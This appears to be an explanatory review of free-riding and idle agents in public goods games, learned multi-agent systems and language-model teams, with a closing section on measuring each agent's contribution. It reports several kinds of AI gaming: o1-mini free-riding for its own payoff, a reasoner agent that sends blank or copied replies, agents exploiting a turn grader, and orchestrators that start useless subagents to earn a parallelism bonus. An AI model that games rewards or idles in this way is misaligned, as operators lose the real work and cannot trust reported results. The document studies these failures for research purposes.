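| No punishment | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular punishment | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong punishment | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

With the noisy record and regular punishment, the students earned 19.10 tokens, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Students with no punishment earned 22.02, but that difference wasn't reliable in a direct comparison of groups, while the drop from 23.66 to 19.10 was. Strong punishment kept contributions high but left people only about as well off as no punishment did.

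If a record wrongly shows 10% of contributions as free riding, its accusations become less trustworthy as more people contribute. Suppose the record covers 100 decisions. If 50 of them are contributions, it shows 50 real cases of free riding and about 5 false ones, so 9% of the accusations are wrong. If 90 are contributions, it shows 10 real cases and 9 false ones, so 47% are wrong. With 99 contributions, 91% are wrong.

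A second, independent observation helps a great deal. In Bonn, each player saw a separate signal. Even with the 50% record, two players who saw the same number for a third player could have been about 95% sure it was right, because two random errors seldom coincide. But they had no way to share what they saw. In Sydney, sharing would not have helped because everyone saw the same error.

In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found that groups cooperated more and earned more when members voted on whom to punish than when each member punished alone, even with an imperfect record of contributions. This was mainly because contributors were punished less. However, Sousa (2010) found that punishment did not promote cooperation when it was enforced so rarely that free riders usually escaped it.

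### Agents that clean a river

Researchers first studied public goods among learned agents in small game worlds. In Cleanup, introduced in 2018, agents collect apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better by picking apples and leaving the cleaning to others, and self-interested learners mostly fail to keep the apples growing. In 2021, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents an extra internal reward for having a good reputation, and varied whether the agents could tell who had cleaned. Agents that could tell learned to take turns cleaning, and so did groups of people who played the same game. This fits the findings on identifiability in human groups, but the researchers built the concern for reputation into the agents, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would acquire it on their own.

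### Language models that free-ride and language models that give

A language model can play a public goods game without being trained on it, because a prompt can state the rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and then decided how much to contribute. Only one of the groups allowed members to reward and punish one another. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. The prompt explained the payoffs but set no goal. It listed every agent's exact past contributions, under labels that changed each round. An agent counted as a free rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

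| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

The first four models, which answer without reasoning at length, never free-rode. Of the others, which reason at length first, o1-mini was the worst. It usually chose the group without sanctions, and its contributions dwindled to zero. In one explanation it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

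The paper's title attributes the lower contributions to reasoning, but the evidence for that is fairly thin. All the reasoning models tested come from OpenAI, so something else in their training may be responsible. Also, o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, although the high setting had only one run.

All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one did the opposite. Rewarding left the group with more tokens than punishing did, because a reward moved one token from one agent to another and a punishment destroyed four. GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, earned slightly more per round than Llama despite contributing 5 tokens fewer.

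Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer models in a game where the group tries to reach a contribution target. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds, and everyone sees what the others gave. If the total reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose all of it with probability $p$. Players who split the target equally each give 2 per round and keep 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 20 when $p$ is below one half. The group should therefore aim for the target only when $p$ is above one half.

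The table shows the average amount a model gave over the whole game when it played with copies of itself. In the last three columns, the prompt used plainer language and told the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk | Risk of 10% or 90% | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
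| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed as much when there was no risk as when there was. Fairness can't explain this, because a contribution at zero risk helps nobody, just as a contribution to a computer helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues call it a default. At zero risk, plainer wording alone made little difference, but stating the goal stopped most of the contributions. Bad arithmetic can't fully explain the behavior either. When the experimenters asked in separate calls which strategy had the higher payoff, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly for each level of risk, but they still contributed the same amount.

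A group could reach its target even when one member stopped contributing. Qwen typically gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so all-Qwen groups almost never reached the target. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, who gave exactly their share, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups never failed. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could still succeed with a Qwen member because they gave more than necessary. Someone who looked only at the success rate would notice the missing contribution in a Gemini group but overlook it in a Grok group. Some models also took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

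Differences between the games probably explain much of why one experiment found free-riding and the other a fixed fair share. In the linear game, the giver loses on every token contributed, so a model that works out its best move gives nothing. In the target game, the 120 units divide into 2 per player per round, which is an obvious amount to settle on, and Gemini still gave exactly that when the prompt no longer hinted at it. At high risk, the equal split is also an equilibrium, so a model that calculates its best move and one that splits equally out of habit will play the same way.

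The models also differed. Qwen and Grok ran without extended reasoning, like the steady contributors in the linear game, and Huynh and colleagues tested no model as single-minded as o1-mini. Because the two experiments differ in their models, games and prompts, they can't show how much each mattered. Running both sets of models in both games would help separate these effects.

### Changing the payoff

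Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, tried to design a reward that makes free-riding unprofitable. In their method, MAC-SPGG (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game), language models work on a problem in turn, and each sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier ones. The last agent's output is the team's answer. Agent $i$ receives

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\,\mathbf{1}(C<B) + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C.$$

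Here $\ell_i$ measures the resources the agent uses, such as tokens, $n$ is the number of agents, and $C$ is the team's score. Each agent receives an equal return on $C$, set by $\rho$. If the score is below the pass mark $B$, a penalty $P$ is deducted from every agent's payoff. These terms make up an ordinary public goods game with a threshold. Liang and colleagues add the last term, a bonus weighted by $\gamma$ that grows with both the team's score and $c_i$, the score of the agent's own output. An agent whose own output scores poorly therefore gets little of the bonus, even if its teammates do well.

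They prove that if $\rho$, $\gamma$ and $P$ are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that holds at every point in the sequence), in which the team passes and every agent contributes a positive amount.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because one condition is that $\rho/n$ exceeds an agent's cost of raising its own score by one point, even at the highest score. That is like raising the return on a token in the four-player game from 0.4 to more than 1, where selfish players would contribute anyway. The condition removes the dilemma for the last agent, whose own score is the team's score. Earlier agents affect the team's score less directly, so the bonus may still matter for them.

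The proof also assumes that no agent's score is ever zero, because a language model always produces something when prompted. Every agent therefore counts as making a positive contribution, even one that writes filler. But an operator would want to rule out the blank and merely summarizing replies that Zhang and colleagues studied.

The bonus also rewards agents for being right, whether or not they contribute anything. On a multiple-choice question, an agent's own score depends on whether its answer is correct, so an agent that copies a correct answer from the previous agent gets full marks, even though the team would have done as well without it.

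In tests with three small models that each saw only the previous output, the mechanism raised accuracy from 79% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 72% to 78% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, scored 92% on GSM8K by itself when given worked examples, so the mechanism mostly brought the team up to the level of its best member. The gain on MMLU is more impressive, since no single model scored above 70%. But when the smallest model was last in the sequence, accuracy on MMLU was between 44% and 56%. These comparisons don't show how the team would do without each agent, so they can't establish whether all three contributed.

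### When nobody can count the tokens

An auditor of an AI team knows much less than the players in these games. The players can see what each member gave, or at least a noisy version of it, and they know that full cooperation would put 80 tokens into the project. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a team of language models that solves 80% of its tasks, so a disappointing score may only mean that the tasks were hard. Each token in the linear game is also worth 1.6 to the group whatever the others give, whereas a second checker on an AI team may add nothing if the first one is good.

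The calculation about false accusations applies directly here, and it is a reason for caution before removing or replacing an agent that looks idle. If nearly all the agents in a system are working, most of the agents that a slightly faulty test flags as idle will actually be working.

Learned agents may not react to unfair punishment as people do. People who were punished despite contributing gave less afterwards, perhaps out of resentment. An agent that learns to maximize its average reward would respond only to how much contributing changes that reward. In the Sydney game, contributing costs a player 10 tokens after the return. Suppose a player is fined a fixed amount $F$ whenever the record shows no contribution. A free rider always pays the fine and a contributor pays it in one round out of ten, so contributing saves $0.9F$ on average. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the fine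 is above 11.1 tokens, compared with 10 if the record were perfect. False fines in training would waste no money, but they would make the updates noisier.

Language models that play from a prompt might react more like people, but the two experiments with them can't show this, because the agents saw every contribution exactly. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat less transparent setting, in which agents harvest a shared resource, have to work out the payoffs from experience, and see only a few randomly chosen peers before they decide whom to punish. This setting tests restraint in taking rather than willingness to contribute, and the information the agents get is incomplete but accurate. A small change to the linear game, showing a wrong number for one contribution in ten, would test whether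 language models, like the players in Bonn, punish more as their evidence gets worse.

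## How training under a shared reward produces inactive agents

Researchers keep finding teams trained on one full shared reward in which one agent does the work and another does almost nothing. The incentives in a public goods game can't explain this, because an agent that isn't penalized for effort gains nothing by idling, and the shared reward even pushes it in the right direction on average. The idleness instead comes from the learning process, in which each update strengthens whatever has worked so far at the agents' current skill levels, without accounting for what an agent might achieve with practice.

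### How an agent learns to stand aside

Suppose two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse for the team, so that player learns to stop shooting. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) takes this example from Matthew Hausknecht's doctoral thesis.

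Suppose the weaker player scores from 10% of its shots, while a pass to the stronger player leads to a goal 30% of the time. If the weaker player shoots half the time and passes half the time, the average reward is 0.2. A shot then earns 0.1 less than average and a pass 0.1 more, so training makes shots rarer. Each update is correct at the players' current level, but the weaker player might have reached 40% with practice, and every update leaves it with less practice at shooting. A player who passes well is still contributing, but if its passes and runs go badly too, the same process can leave it standing still.

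A shared reward can teach one agent to stay inactive even if both agents could eventually work well together. Suppose one agent working alone earns the team 8 points, two agents working in step earn 10, and two agents interfering with each other earn 5. The second agent's work raises the team's expected score only if the two are in step more than 60% of the time, because $10\times0.6+5\times0.4=8$. A beginner is in step much less often than that, so it learns to stay inactive and never gets good enough to help.

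Rewards that teammates earn out of sight cause a different problem, which Sunehag and colleagues call spurious reward. If an agent is turning on the spot when a teammate delivers an item elsewhere, the reward strengthens the turning. This would average out if the teammate's behavior didn't change, since deliveries would follow the agent's other actions just as often, but the teammate is learning too. If the agent tried useful actions mainly while its teammate was still clumsy, and turned mainly after the teammate had improved, turning will look like the better choice. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, who found that agents learning separately can't distinguish a teammate's experiments from chance. Their agents failed even in a game where two players each pick one of three actions.

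More teammates also mean more noise. Suppose each of $N$ agents independently adds an amount with variance $\sigma^2$ to the team's score, and one of them tries two actions $n$ times each. The difference between the two averages has variance

$$\frac{2N\sigma^2}{n},$$

so the agent needs three times as many trials in a team of nine as in a team of three to tell the actions apart. Ben-Gal and Tong found a pattern like this when they trained language models on school maths problems. A training signal that removed some of the teammates' luck sped up learning with nine agents but made no detectable difference with three. Noise has no preference for idleness over any other habit. But an agent that drifts into a habit, useful or not, seldom tries anything else, so it gets little evidence that would correct the habit.

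Finally, an agent may have nothing to add because a teammate already does the whole job, as with the blank-page planner in the hypothetical team of four.

### One active agent in a maze

Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of agents in small mazes. Each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In a task called Fetch, the team scored 3 points when an agent picked up an item on the far side and 5 when it brought the item back. The best plan was to alternate, with one agent reaching the pickup point as the other brought its item back. On the hardest map, a single narrow corridor joined the two sides.

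A single central learner can control both agents, but it must choose among every combination of their actions. With eight actions each, two agents have 64 combinations and four would have 4,096. The central learner settled on an inefficient strategy in which one agent was active and the other was lazy. It received both agents' observations, so one agent's inability to see the other can't fully explain the laziness. Sunehag and colleagues attribute it to the process in the football example, in which the second agent's experiments got in the first one's way and lowered the score. Their main results are team scores, so they don't show exactly how idle the lazy agents were.

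The other obvious approach, in which each agent learns separately from the shared reward, also did badly. Sunehag and colleagues proposed value decomposition instead. Let $Q$ be the total future reward that the team can expect, given what each of its $d$ agents has seen and done so far, $h^i$, and what each does next, $a^i$. The method assumes that $Q$ is roughly a sum with one part per agent:

$$Q(h^1,\dots,h^d,\,a^1,\dots,a^d)\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i).$$

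Training compares the sum of the parts with the rewards the team receives and adjusts all the parts to reduce the error, with no separate target for each part. Each agent then chooses the action that makes its own part largest, which also makes the sum largest.

This handles spurious reward fairly well. When a teammate carrying an item nears the drop point, the teammate's part of the sum can predict the 5 points, because it depends on observations that include the drop point. The sum is then already about right when the points arrive, so little is left to credit to an agent turning on the spot elsewhere. In a game that Sunehag and colleagues plotted, the two parts had largely separated the rewards, each rising before its own agent's pickups and deliveries.

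Across seven tasks, with ten training runs each, value decomposition did much better than either obvious approach, but agents with separate networks still showed laziness on the one-corridor version of Fetch. Sharing one network helped there, because anything one agent learned, the other knew too, so neither could fall behind. The pair learned the task perfectly when each agent also received a label identifying it. But sharing a network caused trouble in a game where an apple was worth ten times as much when one particular agent ate it.

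The sum is exact when each reward depends on only one agent. It can't describe agents that substitute for each other, such as two checkers when either one would catch the mistake. If the first checker reads the answer, the team succeeds whether or not the second reads it too, so the second's part should be the same for reading and skipping. If the first checker skips it, the team succeeds only if the second reads it, so the second's part should be higher for reading. No single part can do both. When the first checker reads nearly every answer, training fits the second's part to that case, and the second has almost no reason to start reading. Sunehag and colleagues expected the problems of shared reward to get worse in larger teams, but they tested only pairs and left it to later work to find out how their own method would scale.

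### Crediting agents that saw the prey

Pina and colleagues also try to separate an agent's own rewards from its teammates', but they do it by withholding the reward from agents that seem not to have contributed to it. They use a test from economics called Granger causality. One series of numbers Granger-causes a second if the past values of both predict the second better than its own past values alone. In their method, the first series is what an agent observes and the second is the team reward. If the test finds a link, the agent learns from the reward. Otherwise, it treats the reward as zero.

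Pina and colleagues built the test in two versions. The first uses hand-written rules. In one game, four agents hunt two prey, and a capture takes two agents at once, so the other two may be rewarded for doing nothing. The rule credits an agent only if it had a prey in view just before the capture. In StarCraft battles, the rule credits an agent for a hit if an enemy was within its range of sight. The second version is a neural network that infers the links from records of successful runs. Using the hand-written rules as the correct answers, Pina and colleagues found that the network matched them 68% of the time in the hunting game, 95% in StarCraft battles with three soldiers a side, and 87% with five.

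The rules are a weak standard because they credit an agent for what it could see rather than what it caused. A bystander that watches a capture gets credit, while an agent that cut off the prey's escape a moment earlier gets none if it has since lost sight of the prey. Granger causality has the same weakness, since a falling barometer helps to predict rain without causing it. Pina and colleagues prove that learning still converges under the modified reward, but it may converge on the wrong behaviour, such as keeping a prey in view to collect reward while teammates do the catching.

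Most of the network's errors were cases where it credited agents that the rule excluded. In the hunting game, these made up 29 of the 32 percentage points of error. Pina, De Silva and Artaud argue in *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter account of the work, that such errors do little harm in training, because a wrongly credited agent goes back to learning from the ordinary shared reward. They would matter much more to an operator using the network to find idle agents, because it would miss the ones it wrongly credited.

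A five-soldier battle with sparser rewards gives clearer evidence of laziness than the maze experiments, because the work counts what each agent did. Only two of the five independently trained agents fired at the enemy, while the other three roamed around. With the inferred links, all five fired. Counting shots measures activity rather than contribution, since a soldier can also help by drawing fire, but it's hard to see what the three roaming agents added.

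### The planner that did the reasoner's work

In most of these games the agents act at the same time, so one agent's idleness may not affect the other's work. Language-model agents often take turns, so the next agent reads a useless turn as part of its input. Zhang and colleagues expected this to discourage laziness, but they still found it in ReMA, a 2025 method by Ziyu Wan and colleagues for training two-agent maths teams.

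In ReMA, a meta-thinking agent plans the solution and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They alternate until the planner sends a finish signal. Both use the same model with different prompts, and every turn receives the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right. The different prompts let the model behave quite differently in each role, so it can be idle as the reasoner while still working as the planner. This can happen even though sharing a network is supposed to protect agents against laziness, as it did in the maze.

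In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a planner and a reasoner had to find how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation in its first turn, but it accounted for the repeated L and not the repeated E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner sent a blank reply. The planner then declared the problem finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the final answer. In other runs, the reasoner summarized or copied what the planner had written. After training with their method, the planner asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoner found both pairs and got the right answer.

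They measured a turn's influence by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. They blocked all attention to the turn's words, in every layer, and compared the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block. If the predictions hardly changed, the turn had little influence. By this measure, the reasoner's influence fell during ReMA training and partly recovered under new instructions.

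The new instructions told the reasoner never to produce blank or trivial replies and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner. The recovery may therefore be due as much to the planner doing less of the work as to the change in the reasoner's instructions. The table gives MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Agents | MATH500 score | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
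| Untrained | 75.0% | 375 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | 372 |
| Trained with ReMA, with the new instructions | 75.6% | 378 |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% | 392 |

The first three scores differ by only three or six problems, which is too few to show that laziness reduced accuracy or that the instructions improved it. The evidence that the reasoner's influence fell is stronger. ReMA's results also differ on other test sets. The next table shows average scores on seven sets of maths problems, including MATH500, for three model sizes.

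| Model size | One agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

At every size, ReMA improved on the untrained pair but fell short of a single trained agent. Someone who watched only the pair's average score would have seen it improve with training, and would have needed the comparison with a single agent to suspect that the second agent wasn't helping.

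### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training formula. The formula takes the average reward of several attempts at a problem as its baseline and divides each run's update by the number of turns, $T$, so that long conversations don't dominate training. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would produce without this division, the actual update is

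$$g_t=\frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Take two runs that begin the same way and earn the same reward, a short one with $T_S$ turns and a long one with $T_L$. The ratio of the sizes of their updates at a given turn is

$$\frac{\lVert g_t^{S}\rVert}{\lVert g_t^{L}\rVert}=\frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{\lVert Z_t^{S}\rVert}{\lVert Z_t^{L}\rVert}.$$

If two runs' updates are equally large before being divided by the number of turns, each turn of a two-turn run has three times the effect of each turn of a six-turn run. Under the theorem, the short run has the larger update unless the long run's undivided update is at least $T_L/T_S$ times as large as the short run's. The proof only rearranges the inequality between the two updates, and it omits two smaller terms that ReMA uses to keep training stable.

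The theorem is correct, but it concerns only the size of an update, which is larger for a short run. The larger update makes the short run's actions more likely if it does better than average, but discourages them more strongly if it does worse. Zhang and colleagues write that a short failed run is penalized less than a long one, but their formula implies the opposite.

The two effects can cancel completely. Suppose short and long runs each succeed 60% of the time, so the average reward is 0.6. A short run's update then has an average weight of

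$$\frac{0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6}{2}=0,$$

and a long run's is zero as well. A preference for short runs appears when both kinds do better than average because some third kind does worse. If short and long runs succeed 80% of the time and the average is 60%, training strengthens both, but the short ones three times as much per turn. If both do worse than average, the preference reverses. So the division can favour short runs, but whether it does depends on what else the team is trying.

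The evidence that short runs make agents idle is a correlation. During the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies were shorter than other runs. Easy problems alone could produce this pattern, since they need few turns and leave little for a second agent to do. If short runs do cause idleness, they may do so mainly through the planner, which decides when to finish. A planner that solves the whole problem in its first turn keeps the run short and leaves the reasoner with nothing to add, as in the "ELLIPSE" example.

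A direct test would remove the division from ReMA, change nothing else, and measure the reasoner's influence again. The published comparison instead adds the division back to the complete new method. Accuracy fell on all four test sets, including from 52.34% to 47.85% on a set of olympiad problems. On AIME 2024, a competition set, it fell from 20% to 13.33%, or from six problems to four. The division therefore seems to hurt performance, at least in combination with the rest of the method. But the comparison reports only accuracy, so it can't show that the division made the reasoner lazy.

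### Paying agents for influence

Zhang and colleagues call their method Dr. MAMR (Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right). Besides removing the division, it gives each turn a small bonus for influencing the next one. To calculate the bonus, the method deletes a turn from the conversation and checks how much less likely the model becomes to write the turn that followed. One conversation gives a shaky estimate, so it averages the result over turns from other attempts that express nearly the same idea. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would penalize influential turns. This is presumably a slip.) A further reward teaches the reasoner to discard its earlier work and start again when that work is misleading it. Writing $\tilde A$ for the credit from the final answer, $\tilde C$ for influence and $\tilde R$ for restarts, all put on a common scale, the credit for a turn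 is

$$A^{\text{step}}=\tilde A+0.1\,\tilde C+0.1\,\tilde R.$$

Under ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew, but Dr. MAMR rewards influence directly, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the reasoner became more useful. A wrong or merely surprising turn can also change what comes next, and confirming a correct step may change very little even if it took careful checking. Dr. MAMR's higher accuracy is better evidence. Removing the influence bonus lowered the olympiad score to 45.31%, a slightly bigger drop than restoring the division caused.

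Not every turn-by-turn reward helps. When Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to grade each of ReMA's turns, training collapsed within about 30 steps. They attribute this to the agents learning to exploit the grader. Ordinary ReMA also collapsed eventually (after 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model), while Dr. MAMR remained stable.

A different averaging problem arises when some agents take part more often than others. If a team calls its search agent mainly on hard problems, that agent's runs will usually score below the team's overall average, whatever it did in them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes this mismatch as a source of unstable training. *Dr. MAS* (unrelated to Dr. MAMR) compares each agent with its own average and scales the result by that agent's own spread. Either change alone made training smoother,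 and using both gave the best final performance. This supports the view that averaging formulas matter in team training, but it doesn't replicate the finding about turns.

### Shared rewards without idle agents

Two projects from November 2026 trained teams of language models on a shared reward without estimating each agent's contribution, and the agents in both divided the work usefully. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) trained a chief executive agent that could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents used the same network and received the same credit. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and some specialists became team leads in software projects. On a set of olympiad proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% with eight hires and 23.8% alone.

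However, the training included some protection against idleness. It penalized the executive for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, and in several environments it ignored runs that earned no reward, to discourage inaction. A time limit also made parallel work valuable, since a lone agent could run out of time. Zarov and colleagues warn that such coarse credit makes the updates very noisy. They needed large batches to make training work, and they doubt that the recipe alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

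These results also do not show that all nine agents were useful. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team recovered about four-fifths of the team's gain, though it took about three times as long. The hiring penalty is also based on the number of specialists, not on what they do, so the executive could avoid it by hiring one that did nothing. Zhang's survey of language-model teams describes a similar failure, pseudo-parallelism, in which an orchestrator starts useless subagents to collect a bonus for working in parallel. Moonshot countered this in Kimi K2.5 by adding a reward for subtasks that subagents finish.

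The other project, *s³* by Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), had no executive and no assigned roles. Four copies of a small model worked at the same time and could message one another whenever they chose. In one task, each agent held a private number and somebody had to submit all the numbers in order. Training under the team reward taught the agents to exchange their numbers reliably, even in teams twice as large as those in training. Rewards for individual success undermined cooperation. If an agent is lazy in this task, the team fails because no other agent has its number, whereas in ReMA the planner could do the reasoner's entire job.

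The second task, a maze search, gave agents more opportunity to idle because the team succeeded as soon as any one of them found the exit. Even so, agents that could communicate duplicated nearly 50% less of one another's searching, and they outperformed independently trained agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

This experiment penalized effort, but the whole team shared the penalty. A successful team lost up to a quarter of its reward, in proportion to how much of its total word allowance it had used. Suppose three agents use their full allowances and succeed 60% of the time while the fourth stays silent. Their average reward is $0.6\times0.8125=0.4875$. If the fourth also uses its full allowance, the team has to succeed 65% of the time to get the same average reward, since $0.65\times0.75=0.4875$. If the fourth agent would add less than five percentage points, the team's average reward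 is higher when that agent stays silent.

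## Measuring what an agent adds

To decide whether the fourth agent should work or stay silent, an operator needs to know how much its work would raise the team's success rate. This requires comparing the team's results with what they would have been if the agent had been absent or had acted differently. There are several ways to make that comparison, and they can give the same agent quite different scores.

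### Removing one agent at a time

Write $v(S)$ for the average reward that a group of agents $S$ earns when it does the task without the others. An agent's marginal contribution to a group is the change in that average when the agent joins:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

The leave-one-out contribution is the marginal contribution to the team made up of all the others. If $N$ is the full team, it is

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

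Suppose an operator could run every smaller group from the hypothetical team of four and found that adding the planner never changed the success rate.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0.6 |
| Solver and either checker | 0.8 |
| Solver and both checkers | 0.8 |
| Any group without the solver | 0 |

The solver's leave-one-out contribution is 0.8, and the planner and both checkers each score 0. The planner is a null agent, so its score is accurate. The checkers score 0 only because each makes the other redundant, and removing both would lower the success rate to 0.6. The sum of the four scores doesn't reveal this, since it equals the team's full success rate of 0.8.

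Leave-one-out scores can also give agents too much credit. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, two agents earn 0 alone and 1 together. Removing either agent reduces the total to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1, and the two scores add up to twice what the pair earned.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley introduced a measure in 1953 that avoids both problems. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept in cooperative game theory, the branch of economics that studies how groups divide what they earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and note how much each one raises the reward as it joins. The Shapley value is the average of that amount over every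 possible order. With $n$ agents,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ join before agent $i$. Adding the planner never changes the team's value, so the calculation for the other three agents needs only six orders.

| Order of joining | Solver adds | First checker adds | Second checker adds |
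|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, first checker, second checker | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solver, second checker, first checker | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| First checker, solver, second checker | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second checker, solver, first checker | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| First checker, second checker, solver | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second checker, first checker, solver | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The planner still gets 0 credit, but the checkers now get some. The credits always add up to the full team's reward, and agents that add the same amount to every group get equal credit.

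Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley values to train teams of language models in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, but they don't test the idea. They write that an agent that duplicates a teammate's work earns almost no credit. The checkers do earn only 0.033 each, but that includes the checker that came first, because identical agents get identical credit. Duplicates can also earn much more than this. Two solvers that each reach 0.8 alone, and still 0.8 together, get 0.4 each.

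*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes how leave-one-out scoring can make each of several attempts at a problem look worthless if they all follow the same successful line of reasoning, because the others remain when one is removed. The Shapley value splits the credit equally among them. The paper covers repeated attempts at a problem rather than agents.

### A checker that copies

Now suppose the second checker only repeats the first one's verdict, and contributes nothing when there is no verdict to repeat. The solver with only the second checker then scores 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the other success rates stay the same.

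| | Leave-one-out, independent checkers | Shapley, independent checkers | Leave-one-out, second copies | Shapley, second copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 0.8 | 0.733 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| First checker | 0 | 0.033 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second checker | 0 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second checker's leave-one-out score is 0 when it copies, the same as when it read the answers. An operator who removes one agent at a time can discover the copying only by removing the first checker, because the success rate then drops to 0.6 instead of staying at 0.8. The first checker's score therefore rises from 0 to 0.2, although it works as it did before. The Shapley value reflects the change directly, because its average includes groups in which the second checker works without the first.

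Neither measure would detect a checker that copies its teammate but reads properly when alone. Every group it belongs to would have the same success rate as with an honest backup, so an operator would have to look at what the checker does while its teammate is present.

Giving each group of agents a number can be more informative than giving each agent one score. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses John Harsanyi's "dividends", which divide a team's value into the amounts each group adds beyond the dividends of the smaller groups within it. With independent checkers, the dividend is 0.6 for the solver alone, 0.2 for the solver with each checker, and −0.2 for all three together. The last is negative because the checkers catch the same mistakes, and the team can't benefit twice. If the second checker copies, only two dividends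 remain, 0.6 for the solver and 0.2 for the solver with the first checker. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members, which hides the negative term.

### What the reward alone cannot show

All of these scores depend on running smaller groups. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that an operator cannot, in general, work them out from the full team's rewards instead. In their proof, two agents each flip a fair coin. In one system, the reward is 1 if the first agent's coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the second agent's coin is ignored. Another system reverses the agents' roles. Both systems earn 1 half the time, so no amount of reward data can show an operator which agent's coin determines the reward.

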